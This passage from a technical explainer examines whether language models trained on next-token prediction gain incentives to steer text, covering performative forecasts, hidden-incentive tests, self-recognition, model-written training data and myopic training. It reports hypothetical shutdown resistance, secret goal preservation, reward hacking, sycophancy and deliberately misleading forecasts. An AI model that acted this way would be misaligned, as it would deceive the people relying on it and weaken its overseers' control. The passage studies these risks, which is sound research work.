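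The lower loss comes from the steering term. If q is the probability the model gives to 0, the loss on the second token under the altered scheme is 3(1 − q) bits, so each extra percentage point on 0 reduces it by 0.03 bits. Under ordinary training, that loss is 1.5 bits for every value of q. The altered scheme doesn't push q all the way to 1, because the first token is still scored against the real log. The total loss is lowest, at about 1.92 bits, when q is about 0.81.

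Oesterheld's comment also covers a subtler form of steering, in which a model leaves notes for itself. Suppose one part of a model can compute the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and a weaker part has to predict the eleventh, 89. The stronger part could write 55.0000000000034, hiding the ninth number, 34, in the last digits, so that the weaker part only has to add 34 to 55. But in training, the weaker part receives the true text, "55", without the note, so the extra digits only make the first prediction worse. Parts of a network can still share information internally through attention, without writing it in the text.

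Feeding a model its own words is not enough to reproduce the altered scheme. A method called scheduled sampling sometimes replaces a real token with the model's own sample during training, but still trains the model to predict the next token of the original text. Huszár (2015) worked out the effect for sequences of two symbols in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*. In the factory log, a real line might be "1, code 5". If the model's sample changes the 1 to a 0, the model is trained to predict code 5 after a 0.

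When training always makes this replacement, the preceding token is unrelated to the one the model must predict, so the model's best policy is to ignore it. On every line, it would give the full stop a probability of one half and each fault code one sixteenth. Its average loss on the second token of the real log would then be 2.5 bits instead of 1.5. Mixing real and sampled tokens gives a result between these two, and Huszár concluded that the method doesn't lead to the true distribution even with unlimited data. Training rewards steering only if the later text responds to the model's choice and the training signal credits that choice for the result.

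### Three predictions about a model that wants to predict text

Some people describe a language model as an agent whose only goal is to predict text well. janus pointed out that we would expect such an agent to make text easier to predict when it can, improve its own abilities, and resist being shut down, since it can't predict text while it is off. janus thought all of this would be very surprising in a model like GPT-3, because its training never samples its output or evaluates the output's effects.

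Training does not reward a model for making text easier to predict, as the factory log example shows, and it does not reward self-improvement either. A model might assign high probability to a page of excellent advice on training language models, but nobody reads the page or acts on it during training. The optimiser improves the model after every batch of text, whether the text is about machine learning or cookery.

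Training also does not reward staying switched on. The loss is an average over the model's predictions, with no bonus for making more of them. Stopping the training run does not raise the loss. Giving high probability to a plea for more training time would just raise the model's loss on texts that don't contain one.

Besides these arguments about what training rewards, there is some evidence about what base models do when they write at length. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had models from four families, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs. They measured how uncertain each model was about the next token as its text grew longer, and compared this with the model's loss on human-written text.

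As the text got longer, the models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, but their uncertainty on their own text rose. For articles and stories, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, while for code the larger models did better. If a model had learned to make its own text easier to predict, its uncertainty should fall as the text gets longer.

Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating errors. An odd token gives the model an unfamiliar context, which makes further odd tokens more likely. The result is evidence against a strong tendency to steer, but it doesn't rule out a weak one, which these errors could hide.

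The same paper describes what deliberate steering towards predictable text would involve. For each candidate token, the procedure estimates H, the total uncertainty the model would have about everything after it, and adjusts the token's probability p as follows:

new probability ∝ p^(1+α) × e^(−αH)

When α is positive, tokens that lead to uncertain text become less likely. Cao and colleagues prove that, if H can be estimated accurately, this adjustment can make a model's text more predictable without raising its log loss on human text. Steering raised the loss in the factory example because the honest model already matched the data. Real models produce text that is less predictable than human writing, and the procedure corrects that error by choosing α to lower the loss on human text. If a model matched human writing perfectly, no adjustment could lower the loss. Cao and colleagues call the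 procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor of H for each candidate token at each step.

### The image model that hid hands

Unlike next-token training, the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN) scores a model on its own output. One network, the generator, makes images, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real.

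janus describes a GAN trained on anime pictures that always drew its characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and a bad hand would give the picture away. The generator chose what to draw, so it could avoid the difficulty instead of learning to overcome it. A model trained with log loss has no such option. When a real picture with hands comes up, its loss depends on the probability it gave to that picture.

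Huszár's analysis helps show how large the difference is. Log loss penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, averaged over real examples. Suppose half of all real drawings show hands, and a generator reproduces the other half perfectly but never draws a hand. Its divergence is infinite because it gives zero probability to drawings that do occur. Averaged over the generator's own drawings instead, the divergence is only 1 bit. GAN training approximately minimises a compromise between the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is about 0.31 bits here and can never exceed 1 bit.

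In theory, a GAN with unlimited capacity and training would also match the data, including the hands. A less capable GAN's generator avoids hands when it can't draw them convincingly. janus suggested that a text GAN might similarly steer conversations away from topics that would reveal that it was not a person. Next-token training doesn't give a model that incentive, although the model may change the subject when it predicts the words of someone who would.

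### Tests for hidden incentives

In the factory log, ordinary training didn't reward steering because the log could not respond to the model. Krueger and colleagues studied the case where the data does respond but the learning algorithm doesn't account for that response. They call the incentive to steer "hidden" in this case, because steering would improve performance but the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist. They designed two very simple "unit tests" to find out which algorithms keep the incentive hidden.

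In one test, a learner forecasts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Forecasting zero for both minimizes the expected error at that step. But if the learner forecasts above 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero at the next step. A learner that does this accepts at least 0.25 of extra expected error now in exchange for an easier problem later.

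The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward and takes a full point off the next one. An agent that looks ahead will cooperate and average 0 points a round instead of −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to value only the current reward, so defecting was the intended behaviour and cooperating counted as a failure.

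Plain learning algorithms passed both tests. In the forecasting problem, gradient descent settled on honest forecasts, even though dishonest ones would have scored better. It computes the gradient with each target held fixed, just as next-token training does.

Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed the results. With large populations, the learners often failed. No learner's gradient rewarded steering, but learners that happened to steer got easier problems and better scores, so selection copied them. More frequent selection made failure more common.

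An algorithm set to ignore future rewards can also act as if they counted, even without any selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each move, on the prisoner's dilemma and set it to ignore future rewards entirely. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that rarely changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. It can therefore estimate that cooperation is as good as defection, even though defecting earns a higher reward in any given round.

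As a remedy, the researchers also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This reduced failures to nearly the level of the plain algorithms, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more, and the remedy did not work there. Recommendations in this simulation always changed users to some extent by design, so the finding is about how much selection added to that change.

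Training one language model by gradient descent on human text resembles the plain algorithms, and it is safer in one respect because the text can't respond to the model, though model-written text in the data complicates this. Choosing among several trained models by their loss on fixed text is safe for the same reason. But if a company released several models and kept the one whose users became easiest to predict, its selection process would be like the one that failed.

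### Applying the test to language models

The November 2023 post *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by a researcher who helped create these tests, proposes trying the prisoner's dilemma on language models. It reports no results, and no one appears to have published a run of the test on a language model since then.

The main difficulty is that the test was designed for learning algorithms that start from nothing and learn from the rewards. A language model has already been trained and needs a way to learn the goal. Researchers could explain the game in a prompt, but the outcome might depend heavily on the wording. In the post, the author prefers to fine-tune the model on the game with reinforcement learning that counts only the present reward. If the model still cooperated with its future self, the author would consider this fairly strong evidence that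 something was wrong with the model, and would advise extreme caution in running it at all. A capable model might also recognise the test, since the paper describing it is probably in the training data.

That may be too strong a conclusion to draw from a failure. The Q-learning result shows that an algorithm meant to ignore the future can produce cooperation on its own, so the researchers would have to show that their fine-tuning method passes when it starts from an untrained network.

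Imitation, which the post also raises, is a harder problem. People often give up something now for a later benefit, and a language model may cooperate because it is predicting such a person. A commenter who pressed this point suggested looking for a behaviour that appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. In reply, someone proposed moving the test far from the training data, for instance by using an invented language, so that simple imitation could not explain the result. Neither suggestion fully rules out imitation, because a model can carry human habits over to unfamiliar settings.

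### Power-seeking by imitation

The same problem limits the safety that consequence-blindness can provide, since a model that predicts people who seek power will still write power-seeking acts. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that consequence-blind training gives a model no reason to gather money or influence as a means to something else. But a model can copy the habit of gathering them from people who have it, without regard to what they are for.

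So even if developers built a perfectly faithful predictor, they would still have to make sure they could trust the characters it produced.

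## When predictions change what is being predicted

Consequence-blindness assumes that the training text does not depend on the model. This assumption can fail when people act on a prediction and change the outcome, or when they publish text that a model wrote and it ends up in the training data of later models.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ, and define the model's performative risk as

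risk(θ) = E[ loss(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ also affects which outcomes occur, a learner that minimised this quantity directly would have the reason to steer that next-token training lacks.

Suppose a forecaster announces probability p for a single yes-or-no event, and the event then happens with frequency f(p). The forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is accurate after people have reacted to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether there will be a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money.

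In a simplified bank run, savers stay calm if the forecast probability of a run is below one half, and a run then happens 2 percent of the time. At one half or above, they panic, and a run happens 80 percent of the time. Forecasts of 0.02 and 0.80 are both fixed points. The expected log loss is 0.141 bits at 0.02 and 0.722 bits at 0.80, because a 2 percent risk leaves much less uncertainty than an 80 percent risk.

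Suppose the newspaper regularly retrains its AI on what happened after the last forecast. Each new forecast then equals the frequency that the old one produced:

pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ)

A first forecast of 0.45 leads to runs 2 percent of the time, so the next forecast is 0.02 and stays there. A first forecast of 0.55 leads to runs 80 percent of the time, so the forecast moves to 0.80 and stays there. The result depends on whether the first forecast is above or below one half, even though 0.45 is closer to 0.80 than to 0.02. Each round of training fits outcomes that have already happened, so nothing in the process favours the fixed point with the lower loss.

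A predictor that took its own influence into account would choose 0.02 from any starting point. This happens to be good for the savers, but the predictor would choose it only because calm is easier to predict. If a low forecast led to runs 20 percent of the time and a high one led to runs 98 percent of the time, the two possible losses would be the same as before, but the high forecast would now have the lower one. The predictor would then announce 0.98 and cause the panic.

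Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is suitably curved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. Without these conditions, it may never converge. For example, drivers may avoid a road when the forecast says it will be congested. If a forecast below 50 percent leads to congestion 90 percent of the time, and any other forecast leads to congestion 10 percent of the time, then no forecast is a fixed point and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 90 and 10 percent forever.

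Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), an informal story about a prediction machine, is a well-known source in AI safety of the worry that predictors might exploit their influence. Demski connected it with oracle AI. An oracle can only answer questions, but people act on its answers, so a machine that sought accuracy by any available means could use self-fulfilling prophecies.

### When the best forecast is dishonest

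In the bank example, the predictor that weighs its influence at least reports the true probability, because f is flat around each fixed point and a slightly different forecast would not change the savers' behaviour. Suppose instead that the risk of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, according to f(p) = 0.15 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.30, with an expected loss of 0.881 bits. If the AI announces 0.10, the true risk is 0.20, twice the forecast. Yet its expected loss is only 0.786 bits, close to the lowest possible. The lower forecast calms the savers, which makes the outcome more predictable and reduces the expected loss by more than the forecast error adds.

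The slope of the expected loss shows how general the problem is. At a fixed point, it equals

f′(p) × log [(1 − p) / p]

where f′(p) is the rate at which the outcome responds to the forecast. The slope is zero only if the outcome doesn't respond or p is exactly one half. In every other case, a small move away from honesty lowers the loss.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule, including log loss, guarantees honest forecasts when the forecasts influence the outcome. Even when the world dampens a forecast's effect and only one forecast would match the probabilities it produces (a fixed point), a different forecast can score best. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts under a quadratic scoring rule were an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

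When an event has two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed so that the best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as desired. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a rule must penalize errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others. No scoring rule can guarantee near-honest forecasts when there are three or more outcomes, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

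These results describe the forecast with the best score, but training may find a different one. In the smooth example, retraining moves a forecast from 0.10 to 0.20, then 0.25, then 0.275, approaching the honest value of 0.30. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a system trained this way could be safer, because its forecasts are honest and the training does not select among fixed points to pursue any goal. But the starting point may lead training to a harmful fixed point, like the 80 percent risk of a bank run, even if nobody intended it.

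### Training on text that models wrote

For a language model, the equivalent of retraining is a new model whose data includes text from the old one. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses an idealised version. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the current model and the rest from people, then for every context

next model's probabilities = (1 − λ) × human frequencies + λ × current model's probabilities

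Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the model and human writing by λ, the share of the data that is model-written. Even if λ is 0.9, less than half of the gap remains after seven rounds and less than a tenth after 22. If all of the data is model-written, the model does not change, since its predictions already match the data.

The gap between the training data and human writing shrinks much more slowly if developers keep all their old data. If each round adds nine model-written texts for every human one, multiplying the number of rounds by a thousand only about halves the gap. The gap still shrinks towards zero, so mixing in unfiltered model text does not by itself move the data away from human writing.

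Hardt's analysis assumes that each model matches its training data exactly. Real models learn from finite samples and can lose rare kinds of text over repeated rounds of training, a problem researchers call model collapse. The analysis also assumes a supply of human writing that models do not influence, but people who talk to models may change how they write.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this influence creates a feedback loop, because a language model's output affects the text from which its successors learn. He gives the example of a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model has or discovers the computation that produced it, training reinforces that computation, because it now predicts more of the text. Over many rounds, training would select computations that make the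 world's writing more like what models produce. The loop is slow while companies train only occasionally on old data, but continuous learning or live access to the web would speed it up.

A small calculation shows when this differs from Hardt's result. Suppose one-tenth of human explanations of a formula use a certain diagram, and half of each new training set comes from the current model. A model that starts out using the diagram one-tenth of the time will keep doing so. Now suppose people repost model-written explanations twice as often if they contain the diagram. The share of explanations with the diagram rises to 14 percent after one round and eventually settles at 25 percent. People's preference for the diagram causes the increase, and training each new model on the previous one's output magnifies it.

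Kulveit stresses that none of this requires the model to want anything. It also differs from steering in the factory log, because training here selects for text that people repeat, which may not be easy to predict. The gradient reinforces a computation because it matches the reposted explanations, and would reinforce it just as strongly if a person had invented the diagram. Selection across rounds can still favour influential text even if no single round rewards influence.

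### What a model should predict about itself

A machine's model of the world can include a predictor without identifying that predictor as the machine itself. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019), a reply to Demski, considers a machine that might model "the Predict-O-Matic" as just one more source of accurate predictions. It could forecast the effects of the Predict-O-Matic's announcements without connecting them to its own choices. A language model that reads news about language models may be in this position.

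If a model did infer that it was writing the text in front of it, log loss would no longer determine what it should predict. In the story of the boy and the vase, a model predicting a human author should give the denial a probability of 0.8. But if the model's own samples supply the next word, a probability of 0.8 produces denials 80 percent of the time, and 0.3 produces them 30 percent of the time. Here f(p) = p for every p, so every forecast is a fixed point. For the same reason, Hardt's model trained only on its own text does not change.

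A model trying to lower its loss through its own influence would choose one of these fixed points where every word is certain. Next-token training on human text does not reward this, but it also does not specify what the model should do instead, because the model's predictions never influence the text in its training data. The model might keep predicting what a human author would write, or it might write what it has learned to expect from an AI.

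*How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports that larger models often become aware that they are generating text rather than predicting existing text. It suggests that they can tell because generated text drifts away from human writing. In the comments, one reader said they would be very surprised to see a model write that it was a language model without being steered towards saying so. Another had seen a larger model do this but could not share the outputs, and expected it to happen even if nobody selected the completions. A third said that many users of base models had noticed the behaviour and that a research group was working on measuring it.

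A later commenter objected that training penalises text claiming to come from a language model unless the training data contains such claims. That is correct for the training texts, but it doesn't settle what happens after a long rollout has drifted into a context they don't cover. Data collected since 2022 also contains many such claims, so a recent base model could make them by ordinary prediction.

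Later experiments measured related abilities. G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's uncertainty as it read all the answers. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) at around 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not show the effect, but the answers it read came from its post-trained version. The OLMo-3 result described earlier is more direct evidence, because that base model read its own text.

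Base Llama did react to its own output in a simpler way. Its uncertainty fell as the text went on when the sampling settings favoured its likeliest tokens, and rose when they favoured unlikely ones. A network that registers how well a text matches its predictions has a possible clue to whether it wrote the text, but it doesn't necessarily use that clue to infer authorship.

Asking models directly whether they wrote a text gives weak results. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most of ten models scored below 90 percent on this question. A model could have scored 90 percent by always answering no if one text in ten was its own. The models did little better than chance when asked which of the ten had written a text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites mixed results from other research, including clear successes and a study that found no consistent self-recognition.

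None of these experiments measured how often a base model, given an ordinary opening, starts writing as if it knew a language model was the author. They make strong self-recognition in base models look unlikely, but they don't settle the commenters' dispute.

### Writing about AI and by AI

If a model falls back on what it has read about AI, changing that material should change its behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1 percent of the data was invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

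The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. In one question, the model chose whether to design its successor to follow the developers' goals or to secretly preserve the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, while another 1,503 had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against its developers' intentions.

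| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions, whereas the bad examples had a small effect that did not. After the same post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, so the effects of pretraining do not simply add to those of later stages. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, and they tested the models on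 choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over a long task.

Descriptions of a model's behaviour can also change how models trained on them behave. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary report from January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, without showing examples. The models then exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents.

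Training on text written by a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even when the text's topic looks harmless. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which made it misaligned more broadly. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1, trained on the altered model's descriptions of itself, became misaligned at a slightly higher rate than the altered model. Descriptions written by the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

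In Hardt's idealised case, a model that trains only on its own text does not change. Practical methods often alter that text, for example by generating answers under different prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that train a model to give similar outputs across related inputs or repeated samples, using 108 models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. The methods generally reduced the exploitation of scoring flaws but increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The paper's evidence suggests that the main cause may be how generating the training answers changes their distribution, rather than the rule for selecting among them.

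All these results fit copying in a broad sense, where a model learns a pattern from text and extends it to new cases. None shows a model steering its future training data. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, other models wrote the added documents beforehand, so the model in training could not influence them. The altered GPT-4.1 did influence its copy, but none of its own training signal depended on what the copy learned. Africa and Mani's methods feed a model's outputs back into its training, but the changes they report do not show that the model produced those outputs because of their later effects.

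Testing for steering would require training a series of models, each partly on text from its predecessor. Researchers could include prompts with two equally common continuations, one of which leads to much simpler text. Copying alone should leave the two about equally common. A steady shift towards the simpler one would suggest steering, but sampling settings that favour predictable text could produce the same shift. To check for this, they could run several series in parallel and train each model on text from another series, much as Krueger and colleagues moved learners between environments. If the shift then disappeared, it would have depended on models inheriting the effects of earlier outputs in their own series.

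## How attention lets a model prepare for later tokens

Attention lets a model use what it computed at earlier positions when it predicts later tokens. Training therefore adjusts the earlier computation partly to make it useful for those later predictions. As a result, a model can learn to prepare for tokens much further on, even though its loss is computed one token at a time. During training, the model can pass this information forward only inside the network, not through the text, because every later prediction starts from the true text.

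### How later positions read earlier ones

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest version of GPT-2). Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward step, which processes the result at each position separately.

In the attention step, position i produces a query qᵢ, and every position j up to and including i offers a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The network computes all of these from the hidden states. Position i then receives a weighted average of the values:

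yᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over j ≤ i, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ)

The positions whose keys best match the query contribute the most. Positions after i contribute nothing, since otherwise the model could read the token it is supposed to predict.

At each layer, a position can read only what earlier positions computed in the layers below. A chain of calculations inside the network therefore cannot have more steps than the network has layers, however long the text is. If a calculation takes more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results into the text.

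### The gradient for three predictions

Suppose a training text has four tokens, so the model makes three predictions. The network uses the same parameters θ at every position, but the gradient is easier to follow if we imagine a separate copy for each: θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. The first prediction depends only on θ₁. The second also depends on θ₁, because position 2 reads the hidden states of position 1, and the third depends on all three copies:

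loss = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + ℓ₃(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃)

The full gradient is the sum of the entries in the table below. The entry ∇₁ℓ₃, for example, measures how the third loss responds to a small change in the computation at position 1. The off-diagonal terms are in bold.

| | First loss | Second loss | Third loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at position 1 | ∇₁ℓ₁ | **∇₁ℓ₂** | **∇₁ℓ₃** |
| Computation at position 2 | 0 | ∇₂ℓ₂ | **∇₂ℓ₃** |
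| Computation at position 3 | 0 | 0 | ∇₃ℓ₃ |

If training shaped each step for its own token alone, only the three diagonal terms would remain. The zeros are there because no position can read a later one. A text with 64 predictions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal terms, many of which may be very small.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Earlier research had shown that hidden states contain information about tokens beyond the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compared two explanations for this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token that is useless for the present prediction but helps with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the present prediction also best serve later ones, so the model helps later predictions without making the present one worse.

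Suppose a story contains the words "The widow opened the letter". If the network infers that she is anxious, that inference is a breadcrumb, because it helps predict both the next few words and her behaviour later in the scene. If the network also infers who must have sent the letter, and this helps only when the sender's name appears a page later, the network is pre-caching.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) offers a third explanation, called circuit sharing. Every position uses the same parameters, so a network that learns to compute a feature where it is needed may also compute it where it is not. Circuit sharing could also explain why the model in the earlier example retrieves the Eiffel Tower's location before it is needed. The model may be preparing for a later question, or it may retrieve such facts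 whenever it reads a famous name, because they sometimes help predict the next word.

Rofin and colleagues separated these influences in a small transformer trained on random games of Othello, a board game in which the position determines the legal moves. Some pieces don't affect which moves are legal next, so the model doesn't need to track them for its next prediction. It represented them anyway, though less well than the others. The researchers followed the gradients through training and found that the immediate loss made no clear contribution to representing these pieces, later losses made a small positive one, and shared parameters probably made a larger one. This was a single training run, but it shows why finding an apparently unnecessary feature is not enough to establish pre-caching.

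### Myopic training

Removing the off-diagonal terms gives a more direct test. Myopic training does this with a stop-gradient. Later positions still read earlier hidden states, but the software treats those states as constants when it computes the gradient, so the later losses can't change how the network computes the earlier states.

Wu and colleagues define a set of parameters θ̃ as myopic if it satisfies

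θ̃ ∈ argmin over θ of Σ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

The last θ is the copy the network uses at position i, and the copies at earlier positions stay fixed at θ̃. The condition holds when, given the hidden states it receives from earlier positions, the network could not improve its current predictions overall by using the current step differently.

The myopia gap is the lowest loss that a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss that any model of the same architecture can reach. If breadcrumbs explain all of a model's preparation for later tokens, the gap should be close to zero. The gap depends on both the architecture and the data, so the same architecture can have a large gap on one task and a small gap on another.

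A small gap doesn't show that an ordinary model does little pre-caching. The model might give up a lot of accuracy on present tokens and gain slightly more on later ones. To check for this, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus. It takes a trained model with parameters θ* and measures how much the loss would fall if the present step served only the present prediction, while the earlier hidden states still came from the original model:

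bonus = max over θ of Σ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

A large bonus would mean that the original model was spending much of its capacity on preparation.

Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to a myopic solution if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and meets some further conditions. A real neural network's loss is not convex, so the measured gap depends on the solutions that two training runs happened to find, and it may differ from the gap in the definition.

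### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparation should pay. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct answer is xₙ. If it is on, the answer is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer transformer can compute sin(10xₙ) in its first layer as each number xₙ arrives, even though the current output never uses it. When a switch turns on, the second layer only has to add ten of these stored results. Without this preparation, the model has to compute a complicated function of ten numbers in one layer.

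When p is 0.01, there is a 90 percent chance that none of the next ten switches comes on, in which case the stored sine is never used. The table shows the loss after ordinary and myopic training, divided by p so that the columns are comparable. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
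| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little or no better than always answering zero, while the ordinary models learned the task even when preparation was usually wasted. The researchers also fitted a linear formula to the hidden states to look for the stored sines. In the ordinary models, the first layer at position n contained sin(10xₙ) but not the sines of earlier numbers, which appeared only after the second layer, as the two-step method would predict. The formula could not have computed the sines from xₙ, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship.

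Two smaller tasks from Rofin and colleagues help explain why myopic training fails so badly in such cases. In one, the model is given ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. It must then predict more tokens, all of the kind that most often came right after an "A". A transformer can solve this if one layer marks each token that follows an "A" and a later layer counts the marked tokens. While the tokens are still random, the marks don't help with the next prediction, so myopic training does not train the earlier layer to make them. None of the myopic models learned the task.

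Many calculations that need two rounds of attention have this structure. Much pre-caching may therefore just store information for later use, without representing what the upcoming text will say. How much of the future text a model represents also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, models carried information about distant tokens in path-finding problems, but mainly about the next few tokens in text generated from a grammar.

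### Measurements on ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. They cut each passage to 64 tokens. The losses are in nats.

| Model | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic (reads the hidden states of the ordinary model) | 3.26 |
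| Unable to read earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12 nats, and the local myopia bonus is 0.02 nats. Reading earlier hidden states lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats and the myopic model's by 1.93 nats, or 94 percent as much. For a model of this size on short passages, most of what later positions use appears to be breadcrumbs.

The remaining difference looks like preparation. In a position-by-position comparison on text from a book, the myopic model did better at the start, where it could devote all its computation to the next token. It soon fell behind as the ordinary model began to benefit from earlier preparation.

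Wu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They concluded that pre-caching is small in GPT-2 but becomes significant in larger models.

The Pythia result is harder to interpret because the researchers started from models that had already gone through ordinary training, then trained them further on 10 million sequences. Training a large model from scratch would have needed much more data. The starting models had probably already learned to pre-cache, and preparation left over from that training could have helped the myopic versions and made the measured gap look smaller. But some of the gap may reflect the disruption of changing the training method, which could be worse for large models. The 64-token sequences also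 left no room for preparation over longer distances, so the gap could be larger for a model reading whole documents.

Informal experiments at Conjecture, the company where "Simulators" originated, gave similar results. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports that researchers there trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data. They tuned the training settings separately for each design so that settings suited to the ordinary models would not put the myopic ones at a disadvantage. Myopia reduced performance only minimally in the smallest model, and the reduction grew with model size. The post gives no figures and cautions against treating the experiments as strong evidence. They add some support to the Pythia trend but cannot show how steep it is.

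The loss gap between ordinary and myopic training depends on more than model size. Rofin and colleagues also tried myopic training on a much smaller, four-layer transformer, using 64-token extracts from simple children's stories. Over ten runs of each kind, the average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is about six times the one in GPT-2.

The two experiments used different text and blocked the gradient at slightly different places. Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the weights that convert earlier hidden states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues stopped the gradient after that conversion, so later losses could not train those weights either. The stricter block may explain part of the larger gap.

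In the children's stories, the myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that recorded a token's position in the original story. It seems that a model can learn simple grammar from the immediate losses alone, but that learning some broader properties of a text depends on the later losses.

Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, without retraining it. They removed thousands of features from its hidden states, one at a time, and compared how each removal affected the next prediction and later ones. Features with mainly delayed effects contributed less to a simple linear forecast of the next few tokens than features with mainly immediate effects. The researchers consider this strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain such forecasts. This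 evidence does not rule out preparation that a linear forecast would miss, such as the marks on tokens that follow an "A". Features related to code or to the formal structure of a text were especially common both among those with the most delayed effects and among those with the most immediate effects.

### Whether the two jobs compete

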